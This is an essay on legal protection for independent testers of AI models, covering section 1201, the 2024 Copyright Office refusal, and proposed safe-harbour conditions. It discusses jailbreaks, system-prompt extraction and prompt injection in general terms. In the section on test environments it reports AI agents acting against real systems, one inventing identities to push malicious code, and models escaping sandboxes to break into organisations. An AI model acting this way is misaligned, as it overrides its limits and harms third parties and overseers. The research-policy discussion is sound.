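*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adopted both the legal and technical parts of the proposal but said that neither should give blanket immunity. Researchers would have to show that they had met the conditions, if necessary after the event. It added that developers can act before any legislation by publishing on their own websites what they permit and a promise not to retaliate. The same month, HackerOne issued standard wording for such a promise (SiliconANGLE, *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor*, 2026). Davidson and colleagues proposed a similar standard "Research Use" addendum to terms of service, which would permit genuine research under ethical oversight.

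Developers have meanwhile invited more testing of kinds that they choose. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) began paying for reports of safety problems that are not conventional security flaws, such as a prompt injection that makes a user's AI agent leak private information at least half the time. Jailbreaks, which make a model ignore its rules, are outside the public programme, though OpenAI runs occasional private programmes for them on subjects such as biological weapons. OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations from its policy for cataloguing security vulnerabilities. Testers can report a jailbreak to OpenAI, but outside a private programme they ordinarily have no invitation to look for one.

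In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to host independent evaluators with "employee-like" privileges, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). These evaluators should see much more than an outsider with an ordinary account could. But the same paper notes that the companies still control the terms and that independent evaluation depends on their goodwill. Invited evaluators also still face legal risk. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that agreements between developers and evaluators include legal protections and a safe harbour, and warns that restrictive terms could prevent evaluators from following up unexpected findings.

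### Evidence of deterrence

Nobody has counted the AI tests that researchers did not run because they feared the consequences. Longpre and colleagues relied on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, and had heard of researchers who delayed projects, waited to see what happened to others, or shared results only with friends. Some chose milder subjects, testing text when images would have been more revealing. Many worked on Meta's Llama models, partly because they could download and run them without an account to lose.

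The authors admitted that the sample was imperfect because it left out people who had never started. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk about the paper, Longpre added that less well-connected researchers feared for their job prospects at the companies as well as for their accounts. A safe harbour could do little to protect those job prospects.

However, the same paper lists dozens of published attacks on commercial models and says that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, so the terms did not stop red-teaming. They more likely influenced who did it and which subjects testers avoided.

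More systematic evidence was published in July 2026, though it concerns computer science researchers in general. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) describes interviews with dozens of researchers in the United States and Britain, and with lawyers and others who had together helped thousands of researchers. Park and Thomas presented the full study, *Above the Parapets*, at the USENIX Security conference. The researchers interviewed cited contract law as a risk far more often than anything else, because their work often meant breaking a system's terms of service. The CFAA came second and the DMCA third, followed by defamation, Britain's Computer Misuse Act and fraud. Defamation becomes a concern when a company disputes a damaging finding, and fraud when a researcher tests a service under a false identity.

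Some interviewees had abandoned projects. Others had found security flaws and told nobody, and one of them said they had refused a large sum for an unpublished collection. Legal threats were costly even when they were weak and came to nothing, although a lawyer's letter was sometimes enough to end them. Several participants said the DMCA exemption for security research did not always resolve their worries.

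The order of the risks matters to anyone who takes that exemption as a model, because researchers who already have it still worry most about contracts, which it does not cover. The numbers should be read with caution, since the study's authors describe it as qualitative and warn against comparing its data quantitatively. AI testers probably have at least as much reason to worry about contracts, because they can rarely access a hosted model without accepting one.

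The evidence about the risks to AI testers has hardly grown. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026) still relies on the 2024 paper for the claim that researchers who probe models risk losing access or receiving legal threats. A new count of suspensions would be valuable, particularly if it included the companies' reasons.

### Developers' objections and the replies

Developers mainly worry that people who want dangerous instructions will pose as researchers, and that a company that has promised not to suspend testers may hesitate to cut off a criminal.

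Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour protects conduct, which a court or reviewer can examine afterwards. Someone who never reported a flaw, or who used the instructions, would get no protection. They add that strict terms mainly deter well-behaved people. A researcher interviewed by Pisaniello and colleagues likewise said that real adversaries do not give up just because the terms of service forbid something.

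This reply is convincing for the legal half of the proposal, because a company loses little by promising not to sue people who turn out to have behaved well. It is less convincing for accounts, because a review a month later cannot take back a recipe the model has already given out. It would help to register testers in advance and to separate blocking an answer from banning the person who asked, two measures that developers often use together. Anthropic already says that running into a block is not in itself a violation of its policy. A developer could keep every filter on for registered testers and promise only that they will not lose their accounts for trying to get past the filters. Most testers would accept that, since they usually want to know whether the filters work.

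Privacy is a second concern, because a model may repeat personal details from its training data, and a flaw in the service may expose other users' conversations. The proposed duty to stop, report and delete works well for a leaked conversation, but not for research into how much personal data a model has memorised, because researchers cannot measure this if they must stop at the first telephone number. They would need separate permission, perhaps limited to testing for data about people who had agreed.

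Developers can also fairly object that thousands of automated queries burden a service that other people are using. The proposal forbids disruption, and a tester who pays for the API and respects its limits is using it as any other customer would. But *Testing the Black Box* found that realistic large-scale tests run into bot controls on the websites and apps that the public uses. A company could solve this by giving registered researchers a higher limit, though doing so would take some staff time.

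Finally, companies have their own secrets to protect. The 2024 paper concedes that admitting more researchers makes it harder to ensure that they all follow the disclosure rules. It also says the trade-off deserves more empirical study, rightly, because neither side has produced figures on how often people misuse research access.

### Two other kinds of safe harbour

The term "safe harbour" is also used for proposals to reward AI developers for submitting to inspection. A developer that passed an independent audit would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm its model caused. California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025, would have worked roughly this way for developers certified by approved private bodies.

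Such a shield protects the company under test but not the tester. It could even work against outside testers, because a developer with a certificate to protect has more reason to dislike an outsider who finds what the auditor missed. If developers can choose their auditors, some will choose lenient ones. A law that shielded audited developers would therefore strengthen the case for protecting uninvited testers.

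The other safe harbour is in section 512 of the Copyright Act, which Congress also added through the DMCA. It protects websites and other online services from damages when their users post infringing material, if the services meet conditions such as removing the material promptly when the copyright owner complains. This safe harbour can work against testers. If a researcher posts a model's leaked instructions on a code-sharing site and the developer claims copyright in them, the site has good reason to take them down first and leave the researcher to object.

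## Why the Copyright Office refused an AI research exemption in 2024

The only direct attempt to protect AI testers through the triennial rulemaking began in 2023, when Jonathan Weiss petitioned to exempt research into bias in AI models. In October 2024 the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the exemption. She called the research socially important and thought it probably did not infringe copyright, but concluded that section 1201 was not what hindered the researchers.

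### How the request grew

Weiss asked for permission to circumvent access controls on "copyrighted generative AI models, solely for the purpose of researching biases". He wanted researchers to be free to share techniques that exposed bias, with safeguards against misuse, but he did not propose regulatory wording. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's recommendation, he did not submit evidence in the first round or attend the hearing. He later endorsed other people's versions of his proposal.

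The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that campaigns for legal protection for security researchers, joined HackerOne and OpenPolicy, a technology policy company, in arguing that bias was too narrow a subject and that the exemption should also cover sexual imagery, copyright infringement and other harmful output. The Council drafted a text modelled on the security research exemption. It covered computer programs on any lawfully acquired device "on which an AI system operates", or on someone else's system with the authorisation of its owner or operator. The purpose had to be "good-faith AI alignment research". A group of academics, several of whom had co-written the 2024 safe harbour paper, then suggested "trustworthiness" as a broader and more familiar word than "alignment", and the Council adopted it.

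The supporters wanted a separate exemption because they doubted that the security research exemption would protect, for example, a tester who manipulates a model into discriminating by race.

However, an exemption that copied the requirement for the operator's authorisation would not have covered most of the research at issue, which took place on hosted models without the developers' agreement. Perlmutter also pointed out that a researcher who had the developer's authorisation would not need an exemption.

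### Supporters and opponents

The NTIA saw the same flaw and proposed dropping the requirement. In its letter of 24 September 2024, which the U.S. Copyright Office published, the agency supported an exemption for trustworthiness research but doubted that several of the testers' techniques were circumvention. If the Office refused the exemption for that reason, the NTIA wanted it to say so explicitly, because the uncertainty itself burdened research. As a fallback, the NTIA asked the Office to read the existing security research exemption as covering at least some of this work.

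John Lynch, head of the Justice Department's computer crime section, also wrote a letter in April 2024, and Senator Mark Warner wrote one in May. Both men stressed the value of research into the trustworthiness and safety of AI systems. Perlmutter never disputed that value, so the letters did not help with the points that decided the matter.

The opponents were ACT, a trade association for app developers; the two bodies that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs; and Joint Creators II, a coalition of film, music and games associations. No AI developer filed an opposition in its own name.

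The disc-encryption bodies feared that a Blu-ray player with an AI feature would count as a device on which an AI system operates, which would let someone break the encryption on films and call it AI research. The criticism was fair, because the draft covered every program on the device, whether or not it belonged to the AI system. ACT warned of damage to "all software markets". Joint Creators II accused the supporters of using the rulemaking as a "back-door mechanism to create new law" while governments were still working out how to regulate AI.

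The opponents' most effective objection was that nobody had identified an access control that researchers needed to break. At the hearing on 17 April 2024, Joint Creators II's representative, Englund, said that terms of service were the real obstacle and that the Office could not "immunize researchers" from liability for violating them. The disc-encryption bodies added that bypassing an AI system's safeguards gives a user no more access to any copyrighted work. That argument helped to defeat the petition, but it was an unusual one for groups that defend digital locks, and if a developer sued a tester under section 1201, the tester could quote it.

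### What the supporters had to show

Perlmutter first narrowed the request to what the evidence supported. She considered only generative systems, because the supporters gave no specific example of section 1201 obstructing research on other kinds, and only hosted ones, because nobody described any trouble with open-weight models or with AI built into devices. The safe harbour paper weakened its authors' case on open-weight models, since they had written that researchers chose Meta's downloadable models precisely to avoid losing their accounts. She accepted "trustworthiness research" as a single purpose, despite its breadth, because researchers used much the same methods whatever failure they were looking for. One study in the record had tested thirteen kinds of forbidden output, from hate speech to financial advice, in the same way.

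Her reasoning on this narrower class comes down to five premises, all of which had to hold for the exemption to succeed:

1. The testers need access to a copyrighted work.
2. A technological measure effectively controls access to that work.
3. The testers' methods circumvent the measure.
4. What they do with the work does not infringe copyright.
5. The ban in section 1201 is what harms their research, or probably will within three years.

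Perlmutter thought that the first was at least partly true and the fourth probably true. The petition failed on the other three.

### Copyright in the software and the weights

A hosted model comes with ordinary software that provides the interface, adds hidden text to the user's prompt, filters answers, and counts requests. Perlmutter thought copyright likely protected at least some of these programs, but she found it much less clear which of them a tester gains access to by getting past a safeguard or a usage limit.

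The Register of Copyrights left open whether copyright protects an AI model itself. Even if it does, she doubted that users of a hosted model gain access to it, because other programs may pass their prompts to the model and return its answers.

The dispute about the model concerns its weights, or parameters. The Copyright Act defines a computer program as a set of statements or instructions used in a computer to bring about a certain result. A developer can argue that the weights fit this definition because they determine what the model produces. But copyright also requires a human author, as the D.C. Circuit confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), and an automated process calculates the weights. People do choose the training data, the model's design and the examples of good behaviour, and a developer could compare these choices to the ones that earn a photographer copyright in a picture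 recorded by a camera. The comparison is strained, because a photographer can see roughly what the picture will be, while nobody chooses or foresees the value of a particular weight. The cost of training does not help the developer either, since the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that effort alone does not earn copyright.

The case against copyright protection therefore looks stronger, at least for weights that come straight out of training. This matters most to a researcher who breaks the encryption on a model stored on a phone. Section 1201 does not apply if the encryption protects only uncopyrighted weights, but it probably does if the encryption also protects program code. In that case, an exemption for "computer programs" might not cover weights that a court regarded as data.

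### Accounts and rate limits

Perlmutter had no doubt that a login system is an access control. The user must supply a password or key, which is the "information" that the statutory definition requires. Someone who hacked the login could violate section 1201.

The supporters had instead described conduct such as opening a new account after a ban or borrowing a colleague's. Most district courts have held that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even when the person has no right to use them. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), a federal court in New York reasoned that a company that had entered a rival's system with a genuine password had not avoided or bypassed the login in its "gatekeeping capacity". Other courts have taken the same view of people who obtained access by deception.

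On this reasoning, a tester who opens a new account after a ban does not circumvent the login, because the login works normally for the new account. This conclusion is well supported, but it applies only to section 1201. Perlmutter added that she was not approving the conduct, and a tester who returns after a clear order to stay away still risks a claim under the CFAA.

Rate limits cap the number of requests a user may send in a given time. Perlmutter concluded that they are not access controls under the statute, because they require users to refrain from doing something rather than to supply information. A tester who programs delays between requests complies with the limit, and OpenAI's documentation explains how to do this.

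She was more tentative about testers who change their network address to avoid a limit. She relied on *CouponCabin v. Savings.com* (2016), in which a website blocked all traffic from certain internet providers. The court held that the block did not effectively control access, because the same people could reach the site through other providers.

### Refusals and content filters

AI developers restrict what their models write mainly by checking prompts and answers with separate programs, adding hidden instructions to the user's prompt, and training the model further to make harmful text less likely. Perlmutter found that none of these methods effectively controls access to a work. An almost unlimited variety of prompts gets through, and users don't have to enter a code or complete a special process first.

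She also thought that adversarial prompts, which testers word to get past the safeguards, would probably not be circumvention even if the safeguards were access controls, because the system appears to process them like any other prompt. Such a prompt may defeat the safeguard's purpose, but it does not disable or bypass the technology itself. Supporters had also briefly mentioned fine-tuning, in which a user trains a model further on new examples, which can weaken its safeguards. Perlmutter expected a claim based on fine-tuning to face several difficulties, including that even harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken the safeguards, which makes them hard to describe as effective access controls.

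Her conclusion that safeguards are not access controls is the stronger of the two. Unlike the encryption on a disc, which keeps a viewer from a film that already exists, a refusal ordinarily keeps a user from an answer that has not been generated yet, and the user is already lawfully using the software that would generate it.

The argument about how the system processes prompts is weaker because it would excuse too much. In many attacks on ordinary websites, the attacker types a specially worded entry into a box that anyone may use, and the attack succeeds because the site processes that entry like any other. A court would be unlikely to conclude from this that the attacker had not bypassed a login.

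The NTIA found one case where a safeguard protects an existing work. Developers give their models a system prompt, hidden instructions that may run to many pages and could well be original enough for copyright. The agency argued that if a developer has trained a model not to reveal these instructions, a tester who extracts them with an adversarial prompt has circumvented an access control. Perlmutter replied only that adversarial prompting, as the supporters had described it, was unlikely to be circumvention. This doesn't fully answer the NTIA, because the main weakness in treating a refusal as a lock is that there is usually no existing work behind it, and here there is one. A better answer might be that the statutory definition describes a measure that people can pass by applying something with the owner's authority, and a model trained to keep its instructions secret has no authorized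 way to get them. But a tester who extracts a system prompt has less reason to rely on the Register's opinion than one who only studies the model's answers.

### Court rulings since the refusal

Federal courts have since considered what counts as an access control in several suits about collecting online material for AI. In December 2025 a judge in New York dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had violated section 1201 by ignoring the publisher's robots.txt files, which ask automated programs to stay away from parts of a website. The judge compared the files to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass. The ruling fits Perlmutter's view that breaking a rule is different from circumventing an access control.

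Two other suits concern SearchGuard, which Google uses to stop programs from collecting its search results in bulk. SearchGuard sends a small test to an unfamiliar visitor's browser. An ordinary browser answers it without the user noticing, but programs that send queries in large numbers usually fail. SerpApi, which supplies search results to other businesses, got past SearchGuard.

Google sued in December 2025 under the bans on circumvention and on supplying circumvention services. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* reports that Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed both claims on two grounds. First, when a results page contains no copyrighted content, SearchGuard does not control access to a protected work. Second, for pages that do contain copyrighted material, such as photographs Google licenses from others, Google had not alleged that it used SearchGuard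 to protect that material with the copyright owners' authority, according to extracts from the July 2026 order on Techdirt, a technology news site. The judge left Google free to try again.

Reddit had brought its own suit against SerpApi and others, including the AI search company Perplexity, for obtaining Reddit posts through Google's results. That court let the claim proceed without establishing that SerpApi had broken the law. According to *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, the court thought it plausible that some of the extracts were creative enough for copyright. It also held that SearchGuard could be an effective access control even though human users can see the same content freely.

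The two outcomes partly reflect different allegations about who owned what. They also reflect a more basic disagreement. Jenner & Block's *Google’s Scraping Suit Highlights Section 1201’s Expansive Reach* describes longstanding splits over what counts as a protection measure and what conduct circumvents one.

The Reddit ruling weakens one part of Perlmutter's reasoning about AI testing. She had taken the ease with which other people or prompts get past a measure as a sign that it does not control access, and the court rejected a similar argument. But the ruling does not imply that a content filter is an access control, because SearchGuard requires a response from the browser before it shows anything, while a content filter blocks some requests without requiring any such response.

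The ruling is a greater worry for researchers who run automated tests through a chatbot's public website, where they may have to defeat bot detection or a CAPTCHA. Perlmutter did not consider that technique. The Google ruling gives them little reassurance, because Google's difficulty was that other people owned the copyrighted material, whereas an AI developer normally owns its chatbot's code. Testers can avoid the problem by using the developer's official programming interface. Researchers in other fields often have no such alternative, and Stoltz (2026), in *Anti-Circumvention Laws Raise the Cost of Knowledge*, points out that researchers and journalists need new tools to make sense of the mass of material on the open web.

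### Fair use

The supporters did best on the fourth premise. They largely repeated the arguments security researchers had made in 2015, and added that they needed to reproduce very little of the code they studied. Opponents responded mainly with fears about films and games, which no longer applied once Perlmutter limited the class to hosted systems. She doubted that the research infringed copyright on its face, but concluded that if it did, all four fair use factors would favour the researchers.

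A future petitioner could build on that finding, but only for similar research. Someone who decrypts and copies an entire model from a device uses much more of the copyrighted work and would have to justify that copying separately.

### Where the harm came from

Perlmutter traced the researchers' difficulties to the companies' control of their own platforms. Even if Congress repealed section 1201, a developer could still suspend a tester's account, refuse to sell more usage, change a model during an experiment or withhold technical details of its output.

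The evidence supported Perlmutter on this. The Council had cited *MasterKey*, a study of adversarial prompts that left the Chinese chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment partly because repeated attempts led to account suspensions. The paper does not say that section 1201 deterred the research, and it reports no such trouble with the four other services it tested. The supporters also cited the artist Reid Southen's work on Midjourney. Midjourney banned him, but he opened new accounts and finished the project, and Perlmutter saw no evidence that the company had threatened a claim under section 1201.

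The academics also submitted their safe harbour paper and open letter, but the paper did not identify a project that anyone had abandoned because of section 1201. They had cited the security researchers' earlier request for an exemption, but Perlmutter replied that those researchers did different work. They had also cited OpenAI's complaint that the *New York Times* had hacked ChatGPT, which she said had no clear link to section 1201, and Weiss's petition, which she said could not be evidence for itself. She also quoted their own statement that legal safe harbours do not prevent account suspensions.

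The NTIA was more sympathetic. It believed the academics who said that section 1201 deterred people independently of the risk to their accounts. It also argued that the statute can cause harm even where a contract bans the same conduct, because breaking a contract may carry a lower penalty. This is a good point in principle, since a researcher might risk a small contract claim but not statutory damages for every act. It would have been more persuasive if the supporters had cited even a few researchers, anonymously if necessary, who had made that choice.

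Perlmutter doubted that a claim against these testers could succeed, so she wanted some concrete sign that they feared one. She said that supporters did not necessarily need to produce a lawsuit or a threatening letter. She also worried that an exemption would imply that anyone it did not cover was breaking the law, when most of them probably were not.

Better evidence of deterrence might not have been enough. Perlmutter said she would have "significant reservations" about the NTIA's version, which would have helped testers most and did not require the operator's authorisation. Earlier exemptions covered works and devices that people had lawfully acquired or accessed, while this one would mainly have covered other people's servers. She mentioned the risk of abuse, the cost of running models for uninvited users, and the possible effect on free and cheap services.

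### A defeat or a useful statement

AI testers received no exemption. They gained no protection for breaking encryption or hacking a login, or against developers closing their accounts. Perlmutter also declined to extend the security research exemption to them. Nobody had petitioned to expand it, she was not sure the evidence would have justified an expansion, and its conditions on lawful acquisition or authorisation would probably have excluded these testers anyway.

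The refusal can also be read as good news, because the Copyright Office explained in detail why common testing methods probably do not violate section 1201. The NTIA had complained that neither side in these proceedings has much incentive to explore that question. A petitioner who argues that an activity is already lawful weakens the case for an exemption, and a copyright owner who agrees gives up a possible claim. An exemption would also have lapsed after three years unless renewed, while a sound interpretation of the statute does not expire. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy called the result a partial win.

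The refusal hurt researchers who must bypass an actual access control. Those who test hosted models by sending prompts through an ordinary account probably did not need the exemption.

Courts do not have to follow Perlmutter's interpretation. Her recommendation advised the Librarian, and the Library of Congress referred readers to it for the full analysis when it published the final rule. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must interpret statutes themselves and may not defer to an agency merely because the text is ambiguous. They can still find an agency's reasoning persuasive if it is thorough and consistent. The passage on logins should carry some weight because it follows a line of court decisions. The passages on network addresses and safeguards are based on what Perlmutter called a thin or limited record, and she repeatedly wrote that something "does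 not appear" to be covered or is "unlikely" to be.

Prosecutors would struggle to prove that a tester who relied on the Register's published opinion had wilfully violated the law. In a civil case, that reliance would be a good argument for reducing damages. However, a developer could still sue, and a court could still order the tester to stop.

### AI research in the 2026–27 cycle

Perlmutter invited researchers to return in the next proceeding if they could show that section 1201 was obstructing their work, and suggested that Congress might wish to act. It is not certain whether anyone returned. Gayed's account of the proposed rule of 28 October 2026 describes six of its ten classes, which cover captioning, disc playback, removing viewer-tracking software from smart televisions, video games (two classes) and repair. None of the six concerns AI research, but Gayed does not name the other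 four. The U.S. Copyright Office's web page on the proceeding gives the total but names only the repair class.

If one of the four concerns AI research, its supporters must make their case by 7 December 2026. Renewing the security research exemption will not fill the gap, because its wording will stay the same.

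## Which conditions carry over to AI testing

The Librarian of Congress declined the AI exemption on Perlmutter's advice that section 1201 was not what stopped the researchers. That decision leaves open whether the conditions of the vehicle and security research exemptions would suit AI testing if the protection came from another law or from developers. People who want such protection often argue for it by comparing AI testing with security research. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), for example, describes the safe harbour that researchers requested in 2024 as "analogous to those afforded to third-party cybersecurity testers".

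### The argument from analogy

Set out in steps, the comparison has four premises:

1. Outsiders who inspect a product find dangers that its maker has missed or hidden, which makes the public safer.
2. The maker can use the law to stop them.
3. For vehicles, a conditional exemption removed that legal obstacle without causing serious harm.
4. Testing an AI model resembles inspecting a vehicle in the respects that matter.

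If all four are true, similar conditions should be enough to protect AI testing. Each is open to a serious objection.

The California report supports the claim about safety. Thousands of people are willing to test models, far more than a developer could hire, and they have more varied backgrounds and fewer commercial ties to the company. As an example of what this variety adds, the Knight First Amendment Institute's post on the 2024 open letter cites vulnerabilities that independent testers found involving languages with little training text.

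Finding a flaw makes people safer only if someone can act on it. Fiat Chrysler could recall its Jeeps, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. Even a developer that blocks one jailbreak may leave many reworded versions working. Reports also take time to check. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin from disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers, reported in September that the maintainer of the data-transfer program curl had reviewed five flaws reported by an AI model and judged only one valid. Five reports are too few to generalise from, and no human tester wrote them, but AI developers could face the same problem on a larger scale. Still, even when a flaw can't be fixed, a hospital that learns how a chatbot fails can decide not to buy it.

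The law is only part of what can stop AI testing, because a developer can usually stop a tester by closing the account, without going to court. An exemption that only removed the right to sue would not prevent this. Any protection for people who test hosted models therefore needs to require developers to keep serving customers whose testing meets the conditions. Neither vehicle exemption contains such a duty.

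Supporters of the analogy also tend to overstate what the vehicle exemption achieved, since farmers still depended on dealers and nobody has measured its effect on research. There is better, though indirect, evidence that it did no serious harm. Carmakers had a strong incentive to document accidents caused by owners who altered their software, yet the concerns they raised in 2026 did not stop the Copyright Office from planning to recommend renewal. Few people may have used the exemption, in which case the lack of accidents is weaker evidence of safety. The record supports the modest claim that lifting the ban under conditions proved tolerable.

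### The car in the garage and the model on the server

The most serious objection is to the claim that testing a car and testing a hosted AI model are alike. A car's owner can take it apart without using anyone else's property, and pays for whatever breaks. A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, which serve other people at the same time. The developer has to supply the processing time for every test and can change the model during an experiment. The right to open one's own car limits what the maker can forbid, while a right to test a hosted model would require the developer to keep serving someone it wanted to turn away.

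Part of this objection can be answered. A tester with a paid account has bought processing time, and an adversarial question costs the developer about as much as an ordinary one. The question alone does not harm other customers, but they are at risk when a tester floods the service or when the model can act on their files and accounts. Most testers want only to ask questions that the developer's terms forbid, not to enter a closed part of its system.

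The rest of the objection still holds. A customer has no general right to ignore the terms of a service and cannot rely on ownership when the company ends the contract.

Lawful possession of a car shows that the researcher did not steal it, leaves the researcher to pay for any damage, and keeps most of the danger away from other people. A hosted model needs separate conditions for these purposes. It therefore makes more sense to start from the purpose of each vehicle condition than to copy its wording.

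### Lawful possession

This condition carries over if changed. It already works for an open-weight model, because a copy that a researcher has lawfully downloaded is much like a second-hand car. For a hosted model, the security research exemption offers only the alternative of authorisation from the system's owner or operator, who is often the company under test. Lawful access would be a better requirement:

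The tester uses a lawfully obtained copy of the model, or accesses it through an account or page open to the public or to customers generally. The tester does not bypass a login or use another person's credentials without permission. A ban the developer imposes because of protected testing does not make later access unlawful.

The last sentence covers a tester who opens a new account after a ban. Without it, a developer could end the protection by banning anyone who claimed it. Because the tester's right to a new account would depend on the reason for the ban, a developer might say that it closed the first account for spam. The developer should therefore have to give its reason promptly and produce the records behind it. A tester who did send spam from the first account would have no right to a second.

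### Help from other people

The permission to use helpers carries over with little change. The repair exemption became more useful once it stopped requiring owners to do the work alone, and AI testers also need help. A tenants' group may suspect that a chatbot gives worse advice to people with foreign names, but have nobody who can send it ten thousand questions and analyse the answers. The wording could follow the medical data exemption in the Federal Register, which covers circumvention "by or on behalf of a patient".

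The helper may now be an AI agent, a program that acts for its user. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose browser can shop on a user's instructions. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), the court treated the agent as "a tool, not a person" and held that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's servers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), because it is the user who accesses them. The court expressly limited its holding to the CFAA and the equivalent California law, and left Amazon free to pursue other claims.

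A rule for testers should likewise hold them responsible for the programs they direct. Human helpers should have to meet the conditions themselves. Otherwise a fraudster could hire an honest laboratory to find a working attack and then claim the laboratory's protection.

### A stated purpose

The purpose condition carries over if changed, because the security research exemption covers only work done "solely" to test for, investigate or correct security flaws. In Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), the supporters of the AI exemption asked for "trustworthiness purposes, not limited to security or safety". That would include bias, but it is so broad that almost anyone using a chatbot could claim to be testing its trustworthiness. A narrower version would be:

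> The tester's main purpose is to find, measure or explain a failure of the model that could harm people. The tester believes, reasonably and in good faith, that the test can do this.

The phrase "good-faith, reasonable belief" comes from the exemption for investigating infringement of free software. It requires the investigator to be honest and to have sensible grounds for the belief. Replacing "solely" with "main purpose" protects a reporter who also wants a story and a team that tests for bias and security together.

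Suppose someone asks a model how to make a nerve agent and later claims to have been checking its safeguards. The person's other conduct may show their purpose, even if the question itself does not. A tester would normally have a plan written beforehand, a record of every attempt and some way of scoring the answers. Someone who asked once, saved the recipe and told nobody would have trouble showing that they were testing. A careful criminal could still write a false plan, so a condition on purpose is not enough by itself.

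### An environment designed to avoid harm

Two incidents in July 2026 show why this condition matters for AI. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents. *Policy Pulse* reported in August that agents took unsanctioned action against real systems in 10 of 122 runs. One agent invented identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The attempts failed, and containing the incident took about an hour.

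Anthropic's models also escaped from test sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and broke into three organisations' systems. The company paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models for several weeks. According to the September issue of *Policy Pulse*, it then required outside testers of unreleased models with reduced safeguards to use a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default.

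That rule suits a model that can break into computers, but it would be absurd for someone asking a public chatbot about mortgages. People who test a hosted model cannot choose where it runs either, although they can choose what they connect to it. The condition therefore carries over if changed:

> The tester takes precautions in proportion to the harm the test could cause. If the model can act on other systems, the tester takes reasonable steps to confine it to accounts, data and machines whose owners have agreed to the test.

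Suppose a tester gives an agent an email account created for the test and blocks all outside addresses, but an unknown fault lets the agent email a stranger. The tester should keep the protection because they took reasonable precautions. If they saw the message leave and started another run without finding the cause, they should lose the protection for that later run.

Latvia's Ministry of Defence took a different approach in a draft law published in July 2026, which would let people look for security flaws in the systems of important service providers. Protection would depend on whether their actions were necessary and whether they overburdened the system or endangered its security or operation. The operative text does not mention intent. *Policy Pulse* objects that such a rule "protects the research that turned out fine", because a careful researcher could lose protection if a fragile server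 crashed. It proposes adding intent to the test and letting researchers rebut a presumption based on the effects.

The objection is sound, although rules about effects have the advantage that a court can read a server log more easily than it can judge a motive. The draft wording above therefore relies on precautions, which a tester can control and other people can check afterwards.

### Limits on the use of results

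The requirement to use results primarily for safety carries over directly. The ban on facilitating copyright infringement needs a replacement, because the greater danger in AI testing is that the results will help someone hurt people. The security research exemption sets no timetable for disclosure. A rule for AI should set one, but only for findings an attacker could use.

The 2024 safe harbour proposal suggested keeping details confidential for ninety days in most cases. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of security flaws and passes them to the companies responsible, normally allows 120 days before it publishes, according to another August issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026). A fixed deadline matters because a company that could demand silence until it had repaired a flaw might never repair it. There is little reason to delay publishing a finding that a model ranks women below equally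 qualified men, since nobody can use it to attack anyone.

> The tester uses the results mainly to make people safer. The tester may immediately publish that a failure exists and how serious it is. If a method could help someone cause serious harm, the tester reports it to the developer and withholds it from the public for ninety days. An independent reviewer may extend this period. The tester does not publish dangerous instructions that the model produced.

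Suppose a tester asks a model how to make a virus spread more easily and receives what looks like a usable laboratory method. The tester should stop once the answer is detailed enough to prove the failure, and should not ask the model to correct the remaining steps. The tester may need to show the answer to a biologist to check its accuracy, so a ban on all sharing would prevent proper assessment.

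The exemption for computer analysis of books and films includes a security standard that is useful for storing dangerous output from AI tests. Universities must protect their collections with "effective security measures", which can mean the measures they use for their own highly confidential information. A laboratory could protect dangerous output the same way. Someone working from a home computer probably could not, and should send the output to the developer and then delete it.

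Publishing before a fix exists is a harder case. Suppose a tester reports a jailbreak, gets no reply, and learns ten days later that criminals are using it. Under the draft wording, the tester could immediately warn the public and name the model, but not publish the method. On the ninetieth day, the tester could publish the method too, even if the developer had not fixed the problem, unless an independent reviewer had decided that it still gave too much help with, say, a biological weapon. The developer should not be able to make that decision alone.

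A tester who published the method on the tenth day, before the waiting period ended, should lose protection for the publication but keep it for the earlier testing, unless the early release showed that the research was never in good faith. If the tester lost protection for both, one mistaken judgment about timing could expose them to a lawsuit over months of careful work. If a government imposed the waiting period, testers might challenge it under the First Amendment, which is another reason to apply it to as few findings as possible.

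### Excluded subsystems

The vehicle exemption leaves out programs "accessed through a separate subscription service", a phrase that could describe nearly every paid chatbot, so copying this exclusion word for word into an AI rule would defeat the rule's purpose. The idea behind the exclusion is still useful, because an AI rule should let testers examine the model while keeping them out of material that belongs to other people.

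The protection covers tests of the model's filters and refusals, but not deliberate access to other people's accounts, conversations or files, or to systems the developer has not opened to customers.

The condition carries over with this change. Its final sentence is necessary because a developer might otherwise describe its filters as a closed subsystem.

Hidden instructions are a difficult case for this wording. The developer has not given customers access to them, but the model receives them in the tester's own session, and they may explain why it gives a biased answer. The fairest reading would protect testers who check whether the model reveals its instructions or who quote the lines that explain a failure, but not someone who publishes the whole text to help a competitor. If the model produced another customer's file, the tester would have to stop, since a second request would be deliberate.

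### Compliance with other laws

Since a 2021 change, researchers no longer lose the security research exemption for breaking another law. GitHub's *The Copyright Office expands your security research rights* (2021) welcomed the change because it removed one way to misuse section 1201 to frighten researchers.

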